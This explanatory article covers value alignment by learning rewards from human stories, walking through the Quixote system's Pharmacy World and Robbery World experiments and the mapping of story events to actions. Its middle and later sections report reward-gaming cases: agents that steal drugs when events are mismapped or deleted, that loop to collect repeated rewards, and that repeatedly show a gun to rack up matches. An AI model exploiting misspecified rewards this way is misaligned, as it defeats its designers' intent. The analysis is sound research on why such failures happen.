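# Turning the values in human stories into rewards an agent can act on

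## What a story says and what a reward function needs

Learning from stories is a way to train artificial agents using written accounts of how people behave. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed it in 2016 as an alternative to listing by hand everything a robot or a game character should and should not do. Their agents use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and comes to prefer the actions that bring the highest total. A story contains sentences like "she paid for the medicine" instead of rewards, and the agent has only its own observations and a fixed list of moves. Research systems differ mostly in how they turn the sentences into rewards, and many of their failures start in that step.

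### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, define it as a tuple of five parts, ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself.
- A is the set of actions. The smallest moves the agent can choose, such as one step north, are its primitive actions.
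- T is the transition function. For each state and action it gives the probabilities of the states that may follow.
- R : S × A → ℝ is the reward function, which assigns a real number to each pair of a state and an action.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γᵏ times its face value.

A policy π : S → A picks an action for every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … Harrison and colleagues use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received and the maximum is over the actions open in the new state s′. Over many attempts, the estimates for earlier steps come to reflect the rewards those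 steps lead to. "Markov" means we assume that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there.

The reward function R has a value everywhere, so a designer who cares about a single event still ends up assigning a reward to everything else. Zero counts as an assigned reward, and so does the small penalty that designers often add at each step to discourage delay.

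An imaginary robot shops in a bakery laid out as a five-by-five grid. It has six primitive actions: north, south, east, west, pay and take. Pay works only at the till and take only at the shelf. Customers in this shop pay before collecting their loaf, but the robot is physically able to take one without paying. A visit ends when the robot has a loaf. The state consists of the robot's square and whether it has paid, which makes 25 × 2 = 50 states and, with six actions, 300 state-action pairs. The robot's designer has a story containing the line "she bought bread". Taking a loaf at the shelf after paying is the only one of the 300 pairs that completes a purchase. The reward function R must also assign a number to each of the other 299 pairs, and the sentence supplies none of those numbers.

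### Why stories

A real shop has far more than 300 pairs, and the proposal is a response to that difficulty. Riedl and Harrison (2016), in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, argue that programmers cannot list every value an agent should respect, so the agent should learn them. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, says that encoding a comprehensive set of values or rewards by hand is intractable for any domain as complex as the real world. The difficulty seems to remain, since *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) still describes human values as abstract, changing, sensitive to context and hard to express.

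Riedl writes that humanity has no user manual to scan into a computer, but it does have its collected fiction. Protagonists live by the values of their culture, whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world, and authors rarely state those values outright. Riedl told Science Friday, in *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), that writers can hardly help putting the values they cherish into their protagonists. This is the basis for the rule that Georgia Tech (2016) described in a press statement. The agent earns reward when it acts like the protagonist of a story, and not when it acts at random or like the antagonist. In the statement's example, a robot must pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. If the reward depends only on speed, robbing the pharmacy is the best plan. A reward drawn from stories about ordinary errands would favor waiting in line and paying.

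The claim that stories carry values rests here on argument, not measurement. Because a protagonist can be a thief, as in a heist film, somebody has to choose the stories, and Riedl's group did. The long-term vision in the interview was to give a computer the stories of an entire culture and have it infer that culture's values. The article version of the interview, *How do you teach a robot right from wrong*, reports that the group was using very simple instructional stories about fetching a prescription drug, and quotes Riedl as saying the work was "still at a simpler stage".

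In a Slashdot comment reproduced in a LessWrong link post about the paper, he also explained that such an agent "simply prefers to not steal after reading and emulating the stories" and has not learned "do not steal". No rule in the agent forbids theft. It scores lower than the alternative under one particular set of reward values, and other values can reverse the order.

Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, raise a different doubt, that stories may lack the detail to describe sophisticated behaviour such as driving a car. Storytellers don't give steering angles, but an agent can in principle learn to steer by trial and error. The objection is therefore strongest where the fine detail is itself a matter of good conduct, such as how much room to leave a cyclist.

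### Stories against demonstrations

In learning from demonstration, an existing way to train agents from examples, a person performs the task and the agent learns from the recording. The recording is typically a complete trajectory in the agent's own environment (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, ...), so it already consists of states and actions the agent can use. Almost anyone can tell a story, but a demonstrator must know the agent's environment and often has to carry out the task physically, which Harrison and colleagues point out can be a serious obstacle for elderly or disabled people.

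Stories are easy to tell but give the learner imprecise information. The teller knows nothing about the agent's environment and may describe things the agent cannot do. Two people will describe the same errand in different words and in a different order. Tellers skip steps they consider obvious, and Riedl says flashbacks and flashforwards are also likely to confuse a machine. But he also points out that a written story can make a character's reasoning explicit, which no recording of movements does.

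Stories also break the Markov assumption. An event late in a story may depend on something that happened many events earlier. For example, a character returns to a shop because she left her purse there that morning, which can't be inferred from the street she is standing in. An ordinary MDP can represent this dependence only if its state includes the relevant part of the past. In the bakery, the state includes whether the robot has paid. Without that information, an honest customer and a thief at the shelf would be in the same state, and no function R(s, a) could reward one and not the other.

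Harrison and colleagues treat their example stories as defining a space of acceptable behaviour. The agent need not reproduce any particular story, as long as its behaviour stays within that space. Inverse reinforcement learning, the established method, instead searches for the reward function that best explains a set of observed behaviour.

### The event mapping

A story event is something that happens in a story, at the level of a sentence: "she bought bread". Let E be the set of story events. The event mapping is then a relation

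C ⊆ E × (S × A),

where (e, (s, a)) ∈ C means that doing action a in state s counts as event e. It has to be a relation and not a function from events to pairs, since an event may have no counterpart in the agent's world, or several. (A bakery with two shelves would have two pairs for "she bought bread", both perfectly honest.) Given C, the simplest reward function pays a fixed amount when the agent performs a pair that counts as the next event in the story, and a default amount for everything else. "Next" again refers to the past, so the agent's place in the story has to go into the state as well.

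The event mapping also appears, under another name, in related research on reward machines. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks progress through a task and issues rewards as events occur. Its events are symbols, and a labelling function ties them to the world. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), this function maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), it maps a state, an action and the resulting state to a set of events. Apart from these details, the labelling function is the event mapping in reverse, since it takes what the agent did and returns the events that this counts as. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* also gives the general form of the remedy for dependence on the past. If every state of the environment is paired with a state of the machine, the combination is an ordinary MDP again.

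Usually a person writes the labelling function. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) count this as a main limitation of the approach, since the user has to write one for each environment and task. They replace the labels with symbolic formulas that the machine evaluates directly on the agent's observations. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) assumes the labelling function is unknown and tries to infer it. So the link is still an open research problem even when the events are clean symbols and no natural language is involved.

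### Four ways for the mapping to fail

The link is harder to make with stories because there is "no guarantee", as Harrison and colleagues put it, that story events correspond to anything the agent can do. The bakery example shows what follows when they don't. Suppose a pair that counts as "she bought bread" earns 10, every other action earns −1, and γ = 1. The robot starts at the door, three moves from the shelf and five from the till, and the till is two moves from the shelf. Stealing the bread takes the robot four actions (three moves, then take). Paying for it first takes nine (five moves, pay, two moves, take).

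| What counts as "she bought bread" | Customer's total | Thief's total | The robot learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| take at the shelf, having paid | 2 | −4 | buy |
| nothing | −9 | −4 | steal |
| take at the shelf, paid or not | 2 | 7 | steal |
| take at the shelf, unpaid only | −9 | 7 | steal |

An event may have no matching action, perhaps because the agent's world lacks one, or because the matching software searches for an action labelled "buy" and finds only "pay" and "take". In a second paper, *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) delete such events from the story before training. Deletion can be harmful. In the bakery, it leaves only the penalty per step, and the agent can end the visit with the smallest total penalty by grabbing a loaf and not paying.

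An event may match several actions, some of them bad. Software that compares words will match "bought bread" to "take bread" and may well ignore whether the robot has paid. Both versions of take then earn 10, and theft scores higher because it is shorter. The designer can still fix this by raising the reward for the honest version above 15, which puts the customer's total above the thief's 7. But the designer must already know which version is honest, and the story was meant to provide that knowledge.

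A wrong match is worse. If the reward function matches a sentence about a purchase only to taking the item without paying, it rewards shoplifting, and raising that reward makes shoplifting more attractive.

Even a correct match leaves a difference in time scale. The three words "she bought bread" cover nine primitive actions, and only the last is rewarded. Harrison and colleagues rely on reinforcement learning to fill the gap, and it does this well, since the agent finds an efficient route from one story event to the next by itself. Learning may be slow, because a robot moving at random will seldom pay at the till and then take a loaf from the shelf. Discounting also weakens the signal. With γ = 0.9, the reward of 10 at the end is worth about 4.3 at the door. The agent's conduct is a more awkward problem, because it fills the gap with whichever actions are fastest. If the shortest way to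 the till cuts through a queue of customers, the robot will take it, because the story event doesn't mention queues.

### The symbol grounding problem

Cognitive scientists call the underlying difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Harnad (1990), in the paper of that name, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language with only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. He argues that a computer that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position, and that whatever meaning its symbols seem to have is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He proposes attaching names to learned detectors that pick out things like horses and stripes from sensory input, so that "zebra" can then get its meaning from "horse" and "stripes". Linking a word or a story event to things the agent can observe or do is therefore called grounding,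 and the event mapping is a modest case of it. Harnad limits the problem to models of the mind, since a machine that performs well without intrinsic meanings doesn't need them. The bakery robot can collect its reward at the right one of 300 pairs without understanding buying, and a person who knows what buying is can write that pair down. In the first test world for Quixote, the system that Riedl and Harrison built on their proposal, the researchers matched the story events to the agent's actions by hand. That world was a simulated pharmacy.

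## Pharmacy World: story events matched to actions by hand

Quixote converts many stories about the same errand into sequences drawn from a common set of events, then merges those sequences into a tree. It uses Q-learning to train an agent that is rewarded for moving along the tree. Harrison and colleagues tested it in Pharmacy World, a small simulated town where an agent has to fetch medicine and bring it home. They wrote the stories and matched the events to actions by hand, so the main result shows how the method behaves when the mapping is correct. They then deliberately introduced two kinds of error into the mapping, and with either kind the agent could end up stealing.

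### The town and its shortcuts

Pharmacy World is a grid with five locations: a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent can walk, enter and leave buildings, and obtain things inside them. It can get money at the bank and use it to buy weak drugs at the pharmacy, or strong drugs if it also has a prescription. Strong drugs are the better outcome. The agent must see a doctor at the clinic or the doctor's office to get a prescription, but the Get Examined action fails a quarter of the time. The task ends when the agent gets home with either drug. In a companion paper, *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) explain that they included the weak drugs so that an agent with no prescription could still finish without stealing.

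The agent can also steal the money or the drugs, which takes no preparation. To withdraw money or buy drugs honestly, it must first ask the bank teller or the pharmacist. An agent rewarded only for getting the strong drugs would therefore tend to steal them, since that takes the fewest actions. The agent can't steal a prescription, because it has to pass the examination to get one.

### From stories to a tree

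Harrison and colleagues designed Quixote to start from ordinary prose. A technique that Riedl, Li and others published in 2013 groups sentences of similar meaning into events and discards sentences that fit no group. It then identifies which events must come before others and which never occur together in the same story. The result is a plot graph, a compact description of every acceptable version of the errand.

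Harrison and Riedl skipped this stage for Pharmacy World and drew the plot graph by hand. The graph has 13 events and permits 213 sequences, each of which counted as a story. A story here is a list of event names, for example "leave house, go to hospital, get prescription, go to bank, withdraw money, go to pharmacy, buy strong drugs, go home."

Quixote merges the lists into a trajectory tree, one list at a time. Starting at the root, it looks for the list's first event among the root's children. If the event is there, Quixote moves to that node; otherwise, it adds a node for the event and moves there. It repeats this step from the current node for each remaining event. Lists that begin alike share their opening nodes and branch where they first differ, so the same event can appear at many nodes. Buying strong drugs, for example, has separate nodes depending on whether the money or the prescription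 came first. The tree for Pharmacy World's 13 events has 827 nodes.

The agent's current node then becomes part of its state. If the agent is in state s at node n and performs action a, its reward is

- 10 × w(e), if (s, a) counts as a story event e that is a child of n, in which case the agent also moves to that child;
- −1 in every other case.

The importance weight w(e) is the share of the stories that contain e. An event in all 213 stories gets the full reward of 10, an event in half of them gets 5, and an event that nobody mentions gets nothing. Harrison and Riedl reason that people mention an event more often if it matters more to the outcome.

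The researchers mapped story events to actions by hand. Almost every event had its own action. The exceptions were getting and not getting a prescription, which are two outcomes of Get Examined, so the researchers attached those rewards to its success and its failure. The mapping also required knowing that the "hospital" in the graph was the "clinic" on the map, even though the researchers had drawn the graph for this town.

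Harrison and colleagues also picked the base reward, and they know of no definitive way to set it. They used 10 because it produced acceptable behaviour in practice, and they expect that other environments would need a different value.

### Why the agent needs a place in the story

People often mention events that an agent can repeat, such as entering a building. Suppose that going to the bank always earned a reward of 10 and leaving earned −1. The agent could enter and leave repeatedly, gaining 9 per round trip. Because Harrison and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 1, the total would have no upper limit, and going home would only stop the agent from collecting more. Discounting makes the total finite, but the agent may still prefer the loop. With γ = 0.9, the loop is worth (10 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.81), or about 48, and completing the errand as intended could easily be worth less if its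 rewards are many steps apart.

The tree removes the loop. After the agent enters the bank, it is at the node for that event, whose children are the events that may come next. Entering again carries a penalty of 1, like any other unrewarded move.

The same failure occurred when Randløv and Alstrøm were teaching an agent to ride a bicycle. The agent learned to circle its goal and collect reward repeatedly. *ELLA* (2021), which gives an agent bonuses for completing simple instructions, cites this example and caps the bonus for each instruction in an episode. It also subtracts the bonuses at the end of a successful episode, so that they speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Quixote could not use that subtraction because its rewards are meant to change the best behaviour, which would otherwise be stealing.

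The tree makes the learning problem larger. In the bakery of the previous section, a tree of this size would turn 50 states into as many as 41,350. Harrison and colleagues accept the longer training because it should happen only once per environment. Some of this growth is avoidable. The tree is a special case of a reward machine, and reward machines can have paths that loop and rejoin (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020, *Reward Machines*). An agent with money and a prescription has the same errand left whichever it got first, so a reward machine could use one state where the tree has two.

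Their machines can also single out misconduct. In one example, an agent delivers coffee in an office, and stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. Quixote's tree has no such rule. None of the stories include theft, so the tree has no node for it, and stealing brings the same penalty of 1 as a step down the street.

### What the agent learned

The agent trained for 200,000 episodes, choosing 80% of its actions at random at first and fewer over time. The researchers then inspected its policy and found that it goes to the clinic first. If the examination there succeeds, the agent goes to the bank, asks for money and withdraws it, asks for the strong drugs at the pharmacy, buys them and goes home. If the clinic's examination fails, the agent still goes to the bank next, then tries the doctor's office. If that fails too, it buys the weak drugs. Assuming the two examinations fail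 independently, the clinic's examination succeeds in 75% of episodes, the doctor's succeeds after the clinic's fails in about 19%, and both fail in about 6%. All three cases fall within the 213 stories.

The way Quixote assigns rewards may have encouraged that second attempt. It rewards each event, so the longer of two acceptable errands earns more whenever the rewards for its extra events exceed the penalties for its extra steps. Even failing to get a prescription earns a reward. Trying another doctor is sensible here, but in a different story the same method could reward an agent for taking unnecessary steps.

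Harrison and colleagues also asked online participants to watch replays of two agents and choose which was more humanlike, or say that both were equally so. Each comparison paired the Quixote agent with either a baseline agent, which earned reward only for coming home with one of the drugs, or a "human" agent, which the researchers scripted from what the majority of three human players did. In total, 83 people made 199 comparisons.

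| Examinations | Compared with | Chose Quixote | Chose the other agent | Equally humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none fails | baseline | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| first fails | baseline | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| both fail | baseline | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| none fails | human | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| first fails | human | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| both fail | human | 8 | 20 | 5 |

Quixote beat the baseline in 74 of 108 comparisons (69%). Against the human agent, the usual verdict was a tie when no examination failed and a loss otherwise. Harrison and colleagues report that the distribution of answers in each row differs from an even three-way split at the 5% level.

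When no examination failed, the Quixote agent and the human agent behaved identically, yet 12 of 33 viewers still named a favourite. A difference of a few votes in this table therefore means little, but the gap to the baseline is far too large to dismiss for the same reason.

The losses came from the order in which the agent did its tasks. After a failed examination, the human players kept trying for a prescription before they did anything else, while the Quixote agent went to the bank in between because that was more efficient. The stories permit either order, and nothing in the reward favours finishing one task before starting another. Harrison and colleagues suggest adding a general preference for staying on task, which a person would also have to specify.

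Viewers judged whether the behaviour looked human, not whether it was right. Grabbing the medicine and running is also quite humanlike, which may explain some of the 20 votes for the baseline.

### Deleting an event

The first mapping test covers story events that match none of the agent's actions. Harrison and colleagues removed single events from the tree, retrained the agent, and checked whether its behaviour still fell within the original stories.

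Deleting most events did no harm, but deleting Withdraw Money, Buy Strong Drugs or Buy Weak Drugs made the agent steal. The researchers point out that in each of these cases the agent can take the same item without asking for it. The other events are safe to delete because later actions physically depend on them. An agent with no reward for going to the bank still has to go there to withdraw money, and an agent with no reward for getting a prescription still needs one to buy the strong drugs.

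With the event gone, buying takes two steps (asking and buying) and stealing takes one. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so stealing scores one point higher. Q-learning picks the higher total however small the difference.

### Matching an event to two actions

In the second test, an event matches too many actions. Harrison and colleagues wrote a short label for each action, and software paired the labels with events by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings.

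Many of the wrong matches were harmless. The software matched Go To Pharmacy to both going inside the pharmacy and going outside it, but the agent can never do both from the same place, so its behaviour did not change. Where the agent could perform all the matched actions and all were socially acceptable, its behaviour stayed acceptable.

Buy Strong Drugs was the exception. The software matched it to both Purchase strong drugs and Pick Up strong drugs, and the second is stealing if the agent has not asked for them. The agent stole unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to make up for the extra step. Since this reward is available only at the right point in the tree, the agent presumably still fetched its prescription and its money before leaving without paying.

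We can calculate how high the reward must be. Suppose there is no discounting and buying takes exactly one more step than stealing. That extra step is the request, which earns no reward and incurs a penalty of 1. Let r_buy and r_take be the rewards for the two matched actions, and let V be the value of everything that follows, which is the same in both cases because both actions move the agent to the same node.

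- Buying is worth −1 + r_buy + V.
- Picking up is worth r_take + V.

The agent buys only if **r_buy > r_take + 1**. If both actions earn 10, theft wins by 1, and if both earn 1,000, theft still wins by 1. A larger reward for the event as a whole does nothing. Only the difference between the two actions matters. (The bakery's threshold of 15 comes from the same sum, with a reward of 10 for theft and five extra steps for honesty.)

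Harrison and colleagues suggest weighting each reward by the confidence of the match, and they later weighted rewards by word similarity in an experiment with a simulated bank robbery. In Pharmacy World, with a base reward of 10, an event that occurs in every story, and invented confidences of 0.9 for Purchase and 0.7 for Pick Up, the rewards would be 9 and 7. The gap of 2 is large enough that the agent buys. With confidences of 0.80 and 0.75, the rewards would be 8 and 7.5, and the agent steals because the gap is only 0.5. The designer would have to raise the base reward above 20 to stop it.

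The importance weight also affects the agent's choice. If only half the stories mention buying strong drugs, the first pair of rewards falls to 4.5 and 3.5, and the agent has no reason to prefer either action. If fewer than half mention it, the agent steals, even though the confidences and base reward are unchanged.

Harrison and colleagues conclude that events like this one need precisely tuned rewards, but precision doesn't seem to be the hard part in the simplified version. Any gap above 1 is enough, and a large enough base reward produces one whenever the honest action is the better match. But if Pick Up has the higher confidence, a larger base reward increases the incentive to steal. Word similarity could produce that match, since even the robot's legitimate task can be described as "picking up a prescription", as it is in Georgia Tech's announcement, *Using stories to teach human values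 to artificial agents*.

### The same dependence ten years later

Newer systems automate more of this work but still depend heavily on the mapping. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models, large models trained on broad data, to write reward machines from task descriptions. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaces a handwritten labelling function with a model that processes images.

One of their comparisons resembles the Pharmacy World tests because it changes only the labels and keeps the rest of the reward construction fixed. A simulated robot had to close a drawer and a window and then engage both locks. It succeeded 97% of the time with true labels, 53% with the model's labels when the system allowed for labelling errors, and 16% with the model's labels when it didn't. On the other three robot tasks, allowing for errors was enough to match the results with true labels, so the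 drop in performance came from particular events, as in Pharmacy World. Here those events were the closed drawer and the closed window, which were the hardest for the model to recognise.

### What the stories supplied

In Pharmacy World, the stories supplied a list of events to reward, the orders in which they may happen, and a weight for each. The researchers, rather than the stories, distinguished buying from stealing in terms the agent could use, by linking the event Buy Strong Drugs to the action of buying and not to the action of stealing. With a base reward of 10 and a penalty of 1 per step, buying was then worth the extra step.

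The researchers also wrote the stories, in the form of a graph of 13 events drawn by two of the system's designers. Riedl argued in the Science Friday interview against cherry-picking stories, since a selection might reinforce behaviour that nobody intended, but this material was hand-picked. Using it was a reasonable way to check the later steps in isolation, and the announcement quotes Riedl calling Quixote only a "primitive first step toward general moral reasoning". But because the trial used no prose, it can't show whether values are preserved when real prose is turned into rewards.

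It also leaves open how much the tree contributed to the agent's honesty. The baseline agent received no reward until it got home, so beating it shows that some guidance along the way helps. Harrison and colleagues did not test a stronger baseline with three handwritten rewards, each given once, for withdrawing money and for buying either drug. Those are the events whose deletion led to theft, and the town's rules already force most of the remaining order, since nobody can buy strong drugs there without money and a prescription. Such an agent might well have been just as honest, and a designer could have written its rewards in a few minutes. Stories would have a clearer advantage in a world with too many shortcuts for anyone to list.

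## Robbery World: events extracted from crowdsourced stories and matched by word similarity

Quixote's other test started from short stories that people were paid to write about a bank robbery. Software grouped the stories' sentences into events, then matched the events to actions in a simulated bank called Robbery World. Harrison and colleagues tried three similarity thresholds for a match. The strictest left the police out of the robbery, the loosest repeatedly rewarded the robber for showing his gun, and the middle one produced a mapping close to one made by hand. All three agents passed the researchers' test of success, but that test is very easy to pass.

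### Sixty robberies in simple sentences

The stories and the grouping method came from Scheherazade, a story generator that Boyang Li built at Georgia Tech with Riedl as his thesis adviser. Earlier generators mostly ran on rules that experts wrote for one setting at a time. *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2012) reports that a simple model of eating at a restaurant took 87 rules, and a game about a school prom took more than 5,000. Scheherazade instead learns from stories that people write on request. *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2013) presented it as a way to generate stories about topics new to the system. Li's doctoral thesis, *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence* (2015), describes the method in full.

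Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, wrote 60 stories about a robbery. Li puts the cost of a typical collection at $36 to $80, with each accepted story earning 60 cents to a dollar. One story includes the lines "John showed Sally his gun. John demanded the money. Sally got the money."

The instructions required crowd workers to write differently from how people normally talk, with one activity and one verb in each sentence, the past tense throughout, and names repeated instead of pronouns. Repeating names meant the software didn't have to work out who "he" was, and the past tense helped because the parser could mistake a word like "purchase" for a noun. Li also corrected misspellings and stray pronouns by hand, and rejected stories that broke too many of the rules.

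He also chose the situation and most of the cast, giving workers a robber called John and a teller called Sally. The workers added the police themselves. Guzdial, Harrison and colleagues (2015) turned Scheherazade into a playable game. In *Crowdsourcing Open Interactive Narrative*, they explain that anyone who is the subject of enough sentences becomes a character.

Most of these choices concern the form of the stories and leave the robber's behaviour open, so they are fairly mild hand specification. Li doesn't claim to have got rid of hand-written knowledge. Somebody still has to know enough about the situation to describe it to the workers.

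### Turning sentences into events

The 60 stories average about 12 sentences each, or roughly 700 in total. To compare two sentences, Scheherazade parses each into pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object. It then scores how close the words in corresponding pairs are in WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. It also gives a little weight to each sentence's position in its story, because only position separates events such as waiting in line for cinema tickets and later waiting in line for popcorn.

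A clustering algorithm called OPTICS then finds dense groups of similar sentences and discards sentences that fit no group. Each group becomes an event. The method's main attraction is that it doesn't need a list of events in advance.

To check the result, Li sorted the robbery sentences himself. He found 44 events, plus 160 sentences (23%) that belonged to none of them. Compared with his sorting, the software had a precision of 0.85, meaning it seldom joined sentences that belonged apart, and a recall of 0.59, meaning it missed about four in ten of the links Li had made. In a preliminary trial, he had crowd workers clean up the clusters, and the share of sentences that matched the event most common in their cluster rose from 72% to about 90%.

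Missed links matter once events carry rewards, because one event can end up as two. Even the cleaner plot graph that Li shows for the robbery has separate events for Sally giving John the bag and John taking it, and for pulling out the gun, showing it and pointing it at Sally. A single gesture may therefore count as several steps of progress, which gives an agent rewarded per event an incentive to choose such gestures.

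### Learning the order

The software next learns which events must come before others. For two events that occur together in some stories, it counts how often each comes first. Its confidence in an order is the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each shared story, would land heads fewer times than that order occurs. If John enters the bank before he shows the gun in seven of ten shared stories, the confidence in that order is about 0.83; if he does so in six, it is about 0.62. Li's robbery graph uses a cut-off of 0.75, so seven stories out of ten would establish a rule but six would not. A later step restores some of the weaker orderings where they bring the graph closer to the typical spacing of events in the stories.

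The software uses another cut-off to determine which events exclude each other. Guzdial and colleagues point out that in the robbery, if John covers his face, Sally can't greet him. The software derived this rule from the statistics of 60 stories, without any worker stating it or any programmer writing it. It is the best small example in this work of software learning a social expectation from prose.

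The finished plot graph permits every sequence that respects its orderings and exclusions, including many that no worker wrote. Li reports more than a million sequences for the robbery. Harrison and colleagues, starting from the same 60 stories, found about 350,000, most of them small reorderings of one another. Different cut-offs could explain the gap, since dropping a single ordering rule can multiply the number of permitted sequences. Harrison and colleagues call these sequences plots, to distinguish them from the stories people wrote.

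To test whether all these plots were acceptable robberies, Li asked online judges to repair 100 plots from his graph by adding, deleting and moving events until each made sense. He also gave them human-written stories and random sequences of the same events for comparison.

| Average per story | Human-written | From the plot graph | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in events | 12.8 | 23.1 | 23.0 |
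| Events deleted | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Events moved | 0.6 | 4.9 | 14.7 |

The graph seems to have the right events in roughly the right order, though judges moved about a fifth of the events in an average plot. About a third of these moves only turned one permitted plot into another, so some of the 4.9 reflect the judges' taste. Quixote treats every plot in the graph as equally good, so any mistake in the orderings becomes part of what it rewards.

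### Matching events to actions by arithmetic

Robbery World has two places, inside and outside the bank, and three characters: John, Sally and the police. They can hand over a note, a bag or the money, open the cash register, and pull out, show and fire a gun or a revolver. Sally can also press the alarm or call the police. One agent chooses every character's actions, one at a time, from a set of 97. The scenario ends when John escapes with the money, is arrested or dies.

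Each of the 97 actions needed a label in words because the software could compare only these labels with the stories. The designers wrote the labels in the style of the stories, including the names John and Sally. They had an advantage because the stories existed before the game did. The test would have been harder if the game's programmer had never read the stories and had called the bank teller "NPC_2".

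To compare a sentence with a label, Quixote looks up a vector for each word, using a method called word2vec that gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. It adds up the vectors in the sentence, does the same for the label, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two sums. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Because an event is a cluster of sentences, Quixote averages over the cluster:

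sim(E, A) = (1/n) × Σ cos(e, A),

where A is the summed vector for the label and e runs over the summed vectors of the n sentences in event E. An action counts as the event if this average is above the threshold. Quixote then deletes every event that matches no action from all the plots, and builds the trajectory tree from what is left.

Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers. Here are some invented ones with three, standing roughly for people, looking and weapons:

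- John = (1, 0, 0) and Sally = (1, 0, 0)
- saw = (0, 2, 0) and noticed = (0, 3, 0)
- shows = (0, 1, 0) and gun = (0, 0, 2)

Suppose the cluster for the event "John sees Sally" holds two sentences, "John saw Sally" and "John noticed Sally". The word vectors in the first add up to (2, 2, 0), and those in the second add up to (2, 3, 0). The word vectors in the label "John shows Sally gun" add up to (2, 1, 2), which has length 3.

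- For "John saw Sally", the cosine is (4 + 2 + 0) / (√8 × 3) = 0.71.
- For "John noticed Sally", it is (4 + 3 + 0) / (√13 × 3) = 0.65.

The average is 0.68, so showing the gun counts as seeing Sally with a threshold of 0.6 but not with 0.7.

Most of that 0.68 comes from the names. Without "John" and "Sally", both cosines fall to 0.45 and the pair fails at either threshold. The effect won't be this clean with real vectors, but shared names probably still raise the similarity somewhat, because almost every sentence and label in this world mentions the same two people. If so, the instruction to repeat names made the matching worse, although it made the clustering easier.

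Adding vectors also loses word order. "John gave Sally the bag" and "Sally gave John the bag" have the same sum, so their similarity is exactly 1, as it is for "John shot Sally" and "Sally shot John". The game's rules may prevent some of these mix-ups, since only the person holding the bag can give it away.

### What the agents did

An action that advances the plot earns twice its similarity to the event, and every other action earns −1. As in Pharmacy World, Harrison and colleagues chose these values because they gave acceptable results. They set γ to 0.9 and trained for 500,000 episodes.

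They also trained two agents without stories, to see what ordinary rewards would produce. One earned a reward for reaching any ending, and the other only if John left with the money.

| Reward | Plots | Tree nodes | Outcome | Counted as consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any ending | none | none | police arrive at once and arrest John | no |
| John leaves with the money | none | none | John enters, opens the register, takes the money and leaves | no |
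| stories, matched by hand | not given | not given | robbery follows one of the plots | yes |
| stories, threshold 0.8 | 3 | 11 | robbery without police | yes |
| stories, threshold 0.7 | 52 | 117 | close to the hand-matched robbery | yes |
| stories, threshold 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John keeps showing Sally the gun | yes |

The agent with a reward for any ending had the police arrest John before he took anything, presumably outside the bank, where he starts. Harrison and colleagues count this as a failure because it skips the whole robbery. They were training characters for games, where the right behaviour is what people expect from a bank robber. The same method is supposed to make a robot behave honestly at the pharmacy, but these stories were about a crime.

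At a threshold of 0.8, the software didn't match any event involving the police to a police action. Quixote deleted those events, and the agent left the police out. The story could then end only with John escaping with the money or dying. This is odd, because "The police arrived" is very similar to the action in which the police arrive outside the bank. Adding up vectors may again be the cause, since the extra words "outside the bank" move the label's sum away from that of the shorter sentence.

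The agent at 0.7 did better. The software still missed the police arriving and Sally taking the money from the register, but the agent performed both actions anyway. This resembles the harmless deletions in Pharmacy World. The police can't arrest John unless they arrive, so rewarding the arrest is enough to make them arrive.

At 0.6, the software matched showing the gun to many unrelated events. The researchers give "John sees Sally" as an example of an event with no reasonable counterpart among the 97 actions. There must have been others, since the plot graph in Li's thesis has Sally greeting John, screaming and crying, and the game has no actions for speaking or crying.

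The trajectory tree was meant to stop agents from collecting the same reward repeatedly. It prevents them from being rewarded twice for one event, but they can still repeat an action for reward when it matches several events in a row. Each match at this threshold gives a reward above 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so four in a row give a discounted total above 1.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 4.1, without John having to move. Taking one unrewarded step before an event worth 1.4 gives a total of −1 + 0.9 × 1.4 = 0.26. With 2,936 plots to choose from, the agent therefore has an incentive to pick one in which the gun counts as a match as often as possible.

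### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold loses true matches, and lowering it lets in false ones. The arrival of the police scores below 0.7, and a threshold low enough to include it would also count the gun as seeing Sally. A single threshold can separate true matches from false ones only if every true match scores higher than every false one, and summed word vectors don't guarantee that.

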